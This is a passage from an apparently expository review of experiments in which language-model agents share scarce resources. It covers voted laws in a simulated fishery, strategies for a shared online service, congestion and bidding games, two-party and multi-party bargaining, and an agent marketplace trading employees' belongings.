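1. The agents discuss the problem and write proposed laws as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member.
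2. The program tries out each law on a copy of the simulation. If the law has an error, its author gets up to two chances to fix it.
3. The agents see a summary of the law and its immediate effects, and vote.
4. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs again every round.

Rehm counts a run as a success if the group lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves. A run can still succeed if the group expels a member. The table gives the success rates over 40 runs, five with each of eight models.

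| Condition | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough fish for everyone | 52.5% | 75% |
| Barely enough, with nothing to spare | 5% | 5% |
| Too few fish for five agents | 0% | 2.5% |
| Too few, with extended reasoning | – | 27.5% |
| Too few, with 100 units in the treasury | – | 27.5% |
| Too few, with one agent enacting laws alone | – | 15% |

Laws seem to help when there is enough fish, but the evidence is not strong. Rehm matched each run with laws to one without. In 12 pairs only the run with laws succeeded, and in three only the run without them did (p = 0.035). But this was one of six comparisons, and correcting for the greater chance that at least one would look good by luck raises p to 0.211.

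When the lake could not feed everyone, the laws made almost no difference. In this condition the lake shrinks until its sustainable catch is 28 units, but five agents need 35. Four need 28, so a group that removes one member early enough can feed the rest. All 11 groups that succeeded with extended reasoning had removed at least one member.

The treasury produced the same success rate much more gently, with 10 of its 11 successful groups keeping all five agents. The shortfall is at most 7 units a round, so the treasury's 100 units could cover it for 14 rounds, longer than the simulation lasts. The treasury therefore removed most of the scarcity, but the agents had to pass a law before they could spend from the treasury, and most groups still failed.

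Letting one agent enact laws alone raised the success rate to 15%, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.062). This agent put all its removal laws into force, but it enacted only about three laws per run, compared with almost 11 in groups with extended reasoning. The test therefore doesn't show how well a more active ruler would do.

### Why groups voted against removals

Agents often proposed removing a member but almost never agreed to it. In the main runs with voting, 17% of the proposed laws had a preview naming members to be removed. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits.

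Many of the rejected laws were harsher than necessary. When the lake had too few fish for five agents, it could still support four if they managed it well, but 91 of the 118 proposals that named agents to remove would have removed at least two. Agents facing removal voted yes 6% of the time and those who would have stayed 18% of the time, so self-interest explains only part of the resistance.

To find out what else mattered, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and had all eight models vote on altered versions of it. One version removed an agent immediately, and the preview named that agent. Another would remove an agent only in a later crisis, and its preview showed no effects.

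| What the ballot showed | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Removal now, with the victim's name | 8.3% |
| Removal later, with the future victim's name | 32.6% |
| Removal later, with no name | 54.7% |

A follow-up suggests that timing matters more than naming the agent. When the preview showed that the law would remove one agent immediately but did not name it, only 15% of votes were in favour. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the delayed removal when they explained their vote, so most had not overlooked it, and showing them the full program did not close the gap.

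Rehm describes the gap as a matter of how the choice is presented, but a voter can reasonably reject a law that expels someone today and accept one that does so only in an emergency. The votes partly fit this reading. When fish were plentiful, the delayed removal law was less popular than a version that raised an agent's catch limit instead, but the two were about equally popular when the lake could not feed everyone.

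The laws that are easiest to pass may act too late. All seven groups that first removed a member in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. The numbers are small, and the groups that acted early may have been in better shape anyway, but waiting also gives the shortage more time to use up the agents' savings.

The wording of the instructions changed the votes more than the timing did. When the lake could not feed everyone, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

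### Which rules need the agents' consent

A promise to fish less, or a leader's plan, works only if the agents choose to follow it every time they fish. One agent that refuses can ruin the lake. A law or a vote to return a catch needs a majority, and the program then applies the decision to every member, including those that voted against it. This can stop one greedy agent but not a greedy majority, and it helps little when the necessary law would hurt the voters.

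Other experiments also support rules that a program or a third party carries out. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to sustain cooperation in social dilemmas, and contracts and mediation led to far more cooperation than repeated play or reputation, according to a review in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026). Players have to agree to a contract or accept a mediator, but after that they cannot back out of cooperating.

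The same review describes a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator guaranteed both sides of each trade. This worked better than letting agents pay to punish cheats or having a court check complaints against public records. *Guardrails Between Agents* reports that prevention also worked better than punishment in its own simulated society, which ran for several game days and allowed a much wider range of actions.

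Agents that design their own rules seem to show the same tendency. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed which rules to adopt in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but always ones that the simulation or an overseer would apply. They never proposed that members pay to punish one another, a method central to many experiments with people.

Some rules apply without the agents' consent. In Rehm's simulation, the program rejects any law that would create savings out of nothing, and the agents cannot vote to change this. A hard limit on the number of model calls works in the same way. But a fixed limit works only if it is set at the right level. A cap of 10 tons per agent sustains a full GovSim lake, but five agents that stick to it can empty a lake of 40 tons in one month. When a lake can feed only four of its five agents, a limit on the total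 catch can save the fish, but someone still has to decide which agent goes without.

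## Large groups of agents that cannot communicate

In the GovSim lake, the agents know that Luke took 20 tons and can ask him why. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, consider a harder case, in which many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one online service that limits how many it will handle. If too many use it heavily, it slows down for all of them. The assistants don't know one another and can't exchange messages, so they can't vote for a leader, fine anyone or ask a heavy user to cut back. An assistant can only change its own use, and if it retaliates by using more, it hurts careful users as much as heavy ones.

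### Strategies written as programs

Asking a model for every decision of several hundred agents would be slow and expensive. Willis and colleagues had the models decide in advance:

1. A model gets the rules of a game and describes a strategy in words. The prompt asks for either a collective or a selfish strategy.
2. The same model turns its description into a short computer program.
3. In each round, the program takes in how many others held back in the round before and chooses one of two actions.

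Three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, each wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games, for a total of 9,216. The first game has a common pool, and the second is a public goods game like the one described earlier but without sanctions. In the third, called collective risk, everyone gains if at least half of the group contributes.

The finished programs need almost no computing power to run, so the groups could have up to 256 members. Developers can also read a program before they let it act. However, the model cannot reconsider once the game has started, and its program reacts to the others only in ways the model planned for.

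In the common-pool game, n agents share a stock S, which starts at its maximum, k. An agent that holds back takes S/(2n), and one that doesn't takes S/n, twice as much. If c agents hold back, the group leaves

S′ = S × c/(2n).

By the next round this has grown to

S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k),

but never to more than k. The table shows one round that starts from a full stock.

| Agents that hold back | Left after the harvest | Regrowth | Stock in the next round |
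|---|---|---|---|
| All | k/2 | k/2 | k |
| Half | k/4 | 3k/8 | 5k/8 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, for good |

If every agent holds back, the stock never shrinks, whatever its level. The agents therefore only have to decide whether to hold back. In GovSim, agents also had to work out a safe limit, which many models failed to do.

### Mixing collective and selfish strategies

Willis and colleagues formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 programs written by the same model, with every possible mix of collective and selfish strategies. They ran each mix 200 times, for 20 rounds each time. Their welfare score puts a group's total earnings on a scale from 0%, the worst possible total in that game, to 100%, the best.

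In the common-pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, even when all four were selfish. In groups of 64, they reached only about 50% even when all were collective. Claude's and GPT's strategies did well at every group size when all were collective. When most were selfish, welfare fell, and fell further in larger groups.

The models ranked differently in the public goods game. Gemini's groups did well even when they were entirely selfish, whereas welfare in Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed once the collective share fell to about 40%. GPT's mostly selfish groups earned nearly the lowest total possible. A developer who tested a model on only one game or group size could therefore misjudge how it behaves in another.

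The models also interpreted the instruction differently. The researchers ran every program through all possible histories of a short four-player game. In the common-pool version, GPT's collective strategies held back 67% of the time, Claude's 51% and Gemini's 33%. These rates are only a rough guide to real play, because many of the histories would rarely occur.

The prompts used four words for each attitude so that the results would not depend on a single word. "Altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial" worked as intended in the common-pool game, but with "collective", all three models produced strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those for the other three words. A user who asks an assistant to act collectively may therefore not get much restraint.

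### When users copy whoever earns more

People can change their assistant if somebody else's does better. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two instructions. A generation goes like this:

1. The program sorts the users' agents into random groups of 4 or 64, until each has played four games.
2. Each user compares earnings with one other user, chosen at random, and may copy that user's model and instruction.
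3. Now and then, a user switches to a different model or instruction by chance.

If both users' earnings are on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of copying is

1 / (1 + e^−(theirs − mine)).

Users have a mild preference for copying those who earn more. They copy someone with equal earnings half of the time, and a user with the lowest possible earnings copies one with the highest only 73% of the time. The effect of this preference accumulates over 2,000 generations. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 simulations.

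| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

One reason for the difference is that an agent in a large group bears little of the damage it causes. The researchers set k to 4n, so an agent that holds back takes 2 units from a full stock and one that doesn't takes 4. Suppose one agent takes 4 units once and everyone holds back from then on. By the formulas above, a group of four loses about 2.8 units in later rounds, including 0.7 units lost by the agent responsible. A group of 64 loses about 2 units, but the agent responsible loses only 0.03.

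In a group of four or a group of 64, an agent gains by taking more if the others don't react. But in the group of four the stock drops by 16%, which the others can respond to, while in the group of 64 it drops by less than 1%.

The other reason is that large groups all have nearly the same mix of users, while small groups vary by chance. If half of all users are collective, a collective user in a group of four has a one in eight chance of meeting three collective partners. Such groups earn a lot, and other users copy their members. In a group of 64, the chance of meeting 63 collective partners is about one in nine quintillion. Collective users therefore almost never have a large group to themselves, and within any group the agents that take more earn more.

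Selfish instructions do not always ruin the pool, though. In the common-pool game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, almost half of them with the selfish version. When users were four times as sensitive to earnings, 87% chose selfish Gemini, and welfare was 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies held back in the first round more often than other models' selfish strategies did, which matters because one greedy round by everyone destroys the stock.

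### How far to trust the imitation result

The simulated users care only about earnings, and they can see what others earn. Real users may stay with a familiar brand, find switching a nuisance, or dislike an assistant that exploits others. Willis and colleagues did not simulate these motives, but they varied how strongly users respond to earnings. When users were a quarter as sensitive to earnings, 36% of those in the large common-pool groups stayed collective, but welfare was only 24%, so slower imitation alone was not enough to keep welfare high in large groups.

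Imitation does not always favour selfishness. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which the more successful half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. After ten generations, cooperation had risen among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fallen among those running on GPT-4o. Those agents played in pairs and could benefit from a good reputation, which anonymous agents in a group of 64 cannot earn.

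The game is harsher than most real services because agents have only two actions. An agent takes either half or all of its share of the stock, whereas a real assistant could send 5% more requests. Overuse would then probably grow more slowly, which would give other agents time to react but also make it harder to notice.

The researchers used low reasoning effort to save money, and more reasoning might have produced better strategies. In the energy-reserve experiment, higher effort helped the same Gemini model a great deal but did not help GPT-5.4 mini, so its effect here is hard to predict. The programs can also identify the last round, and nearly all the selfish ones take the maximum in it, but an online service has no last round.

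### Capacity that is the same every round

A service that can handle 100 requests a minute has no stock to deplete. It can handle 100 again in the next minute, however heavily the agents use it in this one. Overuse harms only the current round, and unused capacity is lost.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested models on a small version of this problem. Each round, three or four agents choose whether to request one unit of a resource that has only one or two units available. They know the capacity and recent demand but can't communicate. An agent that requests a unit scores a point if total demand stays within capacity and loses one if it doesn't. An agent that waits scores a point if the others exceed capacity and otherwise loses one.

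The researchers compared the models with agents that decide at random. If four agents share two units and each requests one with probability one half, demand averages two units, but three or more agents request a unit in 5 rounds out of 16.

| Four agents, two units | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Random requests, probability 50% | 31% |
| Smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku) | 54% |
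| Larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 73% |

The random agents are a demanding standard, because they serve the group while the models were told to maximise their own points. If four selfish players all request with the same probability, each will want to change it unless it is about 65%. At that probability, an overload occurs in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as such players, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness.

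Overload rates varied widely with the agents' personalities. In groups of three larger models sharing one unit, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, about as often as random agents that each request the unit with probability one third. The rate was 70% for contrarians, 81% for agents told that patterns repeat, and 89% for optimists.

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads mainly to similar reasoning. All the agents see the same history, so if demand has been low for two rounds, they may all conclude that it will stay low and request at once. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices and each requests with probability p, the variance of total demand is

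Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With four agents, a correlation of 0.5 makes the variance of total requests two and a half times what it would be if the agents chose independently. But correlation explains only part of the larger models' overloads. An overload takes at least three requests, so a group that requests two units per round on average can cause one in at most two-thirds of rounds. The larger models caused one in 73% of rounds, so their average must have exceeded the two units the system could supply.

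### Why copies choose the same option

Games that reward being different provide better evidence that similarity causes crowding. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models from 2025 or earlier to name a city, a colour and ten other kinds of thing. In one version, a model succeeded only if another copy of it gave a different answer. The copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of people. The rate ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B.

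The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but copies of the same model that reason alike can settle on the same obscure answer. Copies agreed less often when prompted to list many answers and pick one at random. Pairs of different models also agreed less often than pairs of copies.

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested how this affects the value of a better model. In their game, 11 agents each choose side A or B. Those on the less popular side win a point, and the others lose one. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

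| Agents running on Pro | Average score, Pro | Average score, Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

Eleven agents that flipped coins would average −0.25, so the Flash-Lite groups did about as well as chance and the all-Pro groups did much worse. When six Pro agents make the same choice, they form a majority of the eleven and lose. Each row comes from only two or three runs, so the single Pro agent's advantage is too small to trust. However, both runs with six Pro agents showed a clear loss compared with Flash-Lite. Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number to use as it liked. Flash-Lite agents playing among themselves mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations, but few choices in either group followed it, and the Pro agents did not regain an advantage.

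Newer models can sometimes avoid making the same choice as one another. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told each model that it was playing a copy of itself. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in two-player games that required different choices, while several small open models came close to the worst possible score. The researchers called the copies Player 1 and Player 2, and the copies may have used those labels to decide who does what, which hundreds of anonymous agents could not do. The researchers did not test the two stronger models in larger groups because of the cost.

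Using models from several companies might reduce crowding, but perhaps less as models improve. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, compared the simulated trading decisions of seven models. After they removed the part of each decision that responded to mispricing, more capable models' decisions were more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

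### Bidding for a share

A service can also let agents bid for its capacity. Under the proportional-share rule, each agent pays its bid and gets a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bids. For example, an agent that bids a tenth of the total gets a tenth of the capacity.

Suppose five agents bid for 100 units, and each unit is worth 1 to any of them. If the other four bid Y in total, an agent that bids x earns

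100x/(x + Y) − x.

Raising the bid slightly brings in 100Y/(x + Y)² units for each extra 1 paid, so a selfish agent raises its bid until this equals 1. When all five bid the same, Y is 4x and the expression becomes 16/x. Each agent therefore bids 16 and gets 20 units, for a net gain of 4.

If all five bid 0.1 instead, each still gets 20 units but gains 19.9. However, low bids are tempting to exploit because an agent that bids 5.9 against four bids of 0.1 gets about 94 units and gains 88.

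The total of 80 that selfish agents bid is wasted if they bid with effort, because nobody receives it. If they bid money, the provider receives it and can spend it on more capacity. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) describes contests in which participants bid with effort, and everyone gives up what they invest whether they win or lose.

When agents value the resource differently, selfish bidding can also give some of it to agents that would gain less from it. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Johari and Tsitsiklis that total value under selfish bidding is at least three-quarters of the maximum possible.

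Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro bid against one another under this rule. The prompt largely determined what they did:

- Agents that were to maximise their gain in the current round only settled on the selfish bids.
- Agents that were to maximise their total over several rounds changed their bids very slowly, so the outcome depended on where they happened to start.
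- Agents whose prompt gave no time horizon switched between the two patterns, which made their bids unstable.
- Agents whose prompt explained that everyone gains if all lower their bids together did lower them, and pairs of agents came close to the best joint result.

In one of the cooperative runs, an agent cut its bid from 0.5 to 0.1 while its opponent went down only to 0.2. The agent got a third of the resource, but its gain rose from 0.50 to 0.57. It decided to stay at 0.1 and wait for the other to follow. This is weak evidence that agents would keep their bids low without being told to, because the prompt had told them to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones.

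Larger groups of agents cooperated when every agent saw every bid. When they saw only the total of all bids, they behaved erratically and never approached the best joint result. The second result is the most relevant to a service with many anonymous users. An agent can calculate its most profitable bid from the total alone, but it can't tell from the total whether everyone has raised their bid a little or one agent has raised its bid a lot. Two bidders don't have this problem, since each can subtract its own bid from the total to find the other's.

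Agents can also do better when they see less of what the others do. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), agents repeatedly chose between routes that slow down with traffic. Their choices were steadier and closer to the selfish equilibrium when they saw only their own past choices and how much better they could have done. This information is enough to spread traffic over two similar roads, where the selfish equilibrium is also a good outcome. Agents that want to keep their bids low have to avoid the selfish equilibrium, and to do that they need to know whether the others are also bidding low.

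## Bargaining over scarce goods

When agents can both talk and trade, one that needs a resource can offer to buy it from one that needs it less. Agents sharing a simulated lake can talk but have nothing to trade, and agents that only bid for capacity can't talk. In recent experiments, pairs of agents nearly always reached a deal, though often late or on poor terms for one side. Larger groups often failed to agree.

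### What a deal is worth

Suppose one agent holds an hour of machine time worth 40 to its owner, and the same hour is worth 100 to another agent's owner. The seller's reservation value, the lowest price it would accept, is 40, and the buyer's, the highest price it would pay, is 100. The difference of 60 is the surplus. Any price between 40 and 100 makes both sides better off, and the price determines only how they divide the surplus. At a price of 70 each side gains 30, while at 90 the seller gains 50 and the buyer gains 10.

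Delay shrinks the surplus. If the surplus falls by 10% with each round of delay, a deal worth 60 in the first round is worth only 60 × 0.9² = 48.6 in the third.

Researchers usually report the agreement rate (the share of negotiations that end in a deal) and efficiency (the share of the possible surplus that the two sides realize together). The third-round deal has an efficiency of 100% if delay doesn't reduce the surplus and 81% if it reduces the surplus by 10% a round. A deal isn't always the right result. If the second owner would gain only 30 from the hour, no price suits both sides and the agents should end the negotiation without a deal.

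The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that, in theory, selfish negotiators who know both reservation values should agree at once. Suppose two agents take turns making offers, and a deal loses 10% of its value to each of them with every round of delay. The first to propose keeps 31.6 of the 60 and offers the other 28.4. The other agent has no reason to refuse, because the 31.6 it could claim a round later would be worth only 28.4 by then. An agent that loses more from waiting gets less. In practice, reservation values are usually private, and an agent can gain by pretending to need the hour less than it does.

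### Late deals between two agents

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested how close language models come to ideal bargaining. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate the number of units and the total price. The buyer knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that both are equally likely. The agents take turns sending offers with messages for up to ten rounds. Each knows the other's discount factor, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 per round.

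Nine models from 2024 and 2025 each played both sides, in 2,160 negotiations total. Liang and Xu compared them with a Bayesian benchmark, which is how two ideal selfish players would act if they inferred as much as possible from each other's offers. The top models in the table are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, and the weakest are GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B.

| Negotiators | Agreement rate | Average rounds | Surplus realized | Surplus left after delay |
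|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

The agents realized almost as much surplus as the ideal players but lost about a third of it to delay. Qwen3-Max took the longest, averaging 3.75 rounds, and kept only 50.8% of the surplus. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, averaged 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%.

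How much this matters depends on how much the agents lose with each round. In the experiment, the less patient side lost as much as 60% per round, whereas two models can exchange offers in seconds. When both sides lost only 10% per round, the agents kept 74.7% of the surplus. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figure as a stress test, which seems right for most contracts. Delay could matter more for an hour of machine time, which can expire while the agents are still negotiating.

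The sellers' opening offers help explain the delay. At these prices, the best order is 80 units for a buyer with high demand and 40 for one with low demand. An ideal seller opens with an offer that only the high-demand buyer will accept, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer in the second round. The models opened with about 60 units on average. An order of that size would create about 17% less surplus than the best order if demand is high and 38% less if it is low, so the agents had good reason to keep negotiating.

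### Who gets the surplus

A more capable agent often gets its owner a larger share of the surplus. When the smaller GPT-5 mini bought from GPT-5.2, it got 35.2% of the surplus. When the two swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52.3% as the buyer.

This pattern did not hold across companies. Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to top models from OpenAI and Google, although it reached efficient deals about as well as they did when each model negotiated with a copy of itself. It seems to concede a lot as a seller, since the buyer got 91.4% of the surplus even when both sides were Qwen3-Max.

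Patience also affected how the models divided the surplus, but their splits were closer to even than theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, the buyer received 40.2% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. When the buyer was more patient, it received 70.9%, compared with a predicted 91% or so.

Since an agent's patience is a number in its prompt, an owner could claim to be more patient than they are. Liang and Xu regard this as the most effective way for owners to influence the division. But if both owners exaggerate, neither gains an advantage and both may wait longer. Negotiations were slowest, at 3.39 rounds, when both agents were patient. However, the main experimental factors together explain only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounts for 90% of that 15%.

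### Why the agreement rate misleads

An agreement rate counts a deal as a success even if one side should have rejected it. In the supply-chain experiment, 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models ended with one side accepting a contract on which it could expect to lose money, although it had been instructed to reject such offers. The figure was 36.2% for GPT-4o mini, 0.6% for the middle models and zero for the top ones.

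An agent can do badly for its owner even when both sides gain. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate a price with a simulated partner. A program set the partner's reservation value, urgency and rules for making concessions, so every model faced the same 1,800 situations. The table covers the situations in which a deal was possible and counts a failed negotiation as a share of zero.

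| Negotiator | Agreement rate | Share of the surplus for its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 19% |
| Program that concedes 30% each time | 99.9% | 39% |

The program in the last row closes 30% of the remaining gap to its own limit with each offer. It reaches a deal as often as any of the models but gets much less for its owner than the recent models do.

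Doubao, a ByteDance model, made a deal almost every time and got about half of the surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 made slightly fewer deals and got over two-thirds, but Doubao's negotiations produced slightly more surplus for the two sides combined. Any price between the two reservation values realizes the whole surplus, so hard bargaining only shifts surplus from one side to the other, while a missed deal loses it for both. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did about as well for its owner as Claude Opus 4.6 but missed one possible deal in twenty. If the goal is to get scarce machine time to the people who need it most, missed deals therefore matter more than which side bargains better.

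When no price could suit both sides, the models almost always left without a deal. Only one of the 13, Qwen3.6-Plus, agreed to a price anyway, apparently once in 600 attempts.

All 13 models got a smaller share when their partner's tone gave clues about how firm it was than when it gave very few. The drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, even though an ideal negotiator could only gain from the extra information. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their play brittle.

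### People and models in the same game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that people also fall well short of the best possible result. In the study, 216 people played a trading game in groups of three and kept what they gained. Groups of agents then played from the same starting positions. Each player has ten chips in each of two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1, so players can gain by swapping chips they value little. They take turns proposing swaps, without chat, until each has made three proposals.

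In the version with three colours, people realized 59% of the gains possible without anyone losing, and GPT-4o realized 62%. Across all versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro realized between 42% and 45%. Programs written for the game, which estimated how much the other players valued their chips, reached 74% to 80%.

People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People mostly proposed swapping about equal numbers of chips, even with strangers they would never knowingly meet again, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one and sometimes at a loss. Other models accepted most of these offers. The special programs asked for more than they gave, and the others often rejected their offers.

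A player that accepts a trade quickly may not have enough chips left for a better one. In one game, a player valued blue chips at 30 cents and red chips at 10 cents. It traded nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. A turn later, another player offered ten blue chips for ten red, a trade worth $2.00 to the first player, but it had only one red chip left. Agents running on GPT-4o often missed later opportunities in this way.

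People, models and programs each played only against their own kind, so the experiment doesn't show how a generous model would fare against a tough human. This setup also suits the special programs, which assume that other players accept any trade that benefits those players, because that was always true when the programs played one another. Both language models date from 2024. Qian and colleagues also tried two smaller models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these could not reliably propose valid trades.

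### Agents trading people's belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents negotiated over people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and at what prices. Each employee got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without asking the employees for approval.

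Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. The employees did not know which market was real until the end. In the real one, which used only Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

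Opus, the stronger model, got better results than Haiku for the people it represented. In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku (p = 0.001). Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The price differences may overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found more eager ones.

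The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. They were ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, where a difference of a few dollars is easy to miss. The sample is also too small to rule out that most people would prefer the stronger agent.

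Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to how often it sold or what it paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. This fits the effect of patience in Liang and Xu's experiment, since a higher minimum price or a smaller loss from waiting changes which deals an agent should accept, while an aggressive tone doesn't.

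The market was friendly. The agents traded for volunteers from one company, Anthropic supplied the money, and an owner whose agent failed to sell a snowboard kept it. Agents face a harder problem when they compete for something that all their owners need.

### When more than two sides must agree

Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) turned an exercise for teaching negotiation into a test of group negotiation. Six parties must settle five questions about a construction project, such as how tall a tower should be. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 rounds of proposals, the leading party makes a final proposal. It passes if at least five of the six parties reach their minimum, including the two with a veto. In the basic game, 55 of the 720 possible deals pass, and 12 of those meet every party's minimum.

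Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the test with more models, playing 20 games for each result. They also wrote a simple program that needs no conversation. Each party in turn changes the latest proposal in its own favour, one question at a time, until the proposal meets that party's minimum. The table shows how often the final proposal passed. The GPT-4 figures come from the original study.

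| Game | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 81% | 55% | 80% | 85% | 63% |
| Game 1 | 65% | 35% | 25% | 80% | 79% |
| Game 2 | 70% | 15% | 40% | 30% | 68% |
| Game 3 | 86% | 55% | 0% | 80% | 83% |

The ranking of the models changes from game to game. Mistral Small did much better than GPT-4o mini in the basic game but failed every time in game 3. Results also depended on the prompt. With the full prompt, 60% of GPT-4o mini's games passed. This fell to 5% when the researchers removed only the step in which agents consider the others' preferences, but it was 65% when they removed all four optional parts, including that step. A single score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model negotiates in general.

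The reproduction also found faults in the test. When a model left out the marker around its public answer, the program showed its private notes to everyone, which caused most of the apparent leaks of secret scores in the new runs. The games were also less varied than they seemed, since all five original games and all ten new ones that the researchers generated with the original prompt were about construction projects.

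The simple program did about as well as GPT-4 overall and more often found a deal that met all six parties' minimums. It did so in 47%, 70%, 58% and 82% of runs in the four games, compared with 33%, 10%, 40% and 81% for GPT-4. One likely reason is that each party in the program stops asking for more once it has enough. Newer models narrow the gap. In the basic game, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 passed 90% of the time and met all six minimums 65% of the time.

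The effect of greed depended on who was greedy. When every agent was greedy, Qwen2.5-72B's rate in the basic game fell from 85% to 15%. When only the leading party was greedy, it fell to 50%, probably because that party has a veto and makes the final proposal. When only a party without a veto was greedy, the rate rose to 95%. The other five parties may have conceded sooner, but with 20 games the rise could also be due to chance.

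### Dividing GPUs without giving too much away

A task in *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, 2025) closely resembles the problem of sharing compute. Three research teams have to divide 200 graphics processors (GPUs), with 100 in the eastern US, 85 in Asia and 15 in Europe. The computer vision team needs at least 60 and the language team at least 75. One of the language team's secrets is that, with at least 85 GPUs, it could move its deadline from 45 days to 60 for a small penalty. If the other teams learned this, they could press it to wait, but they can't know what it could give up unless it reveals something.

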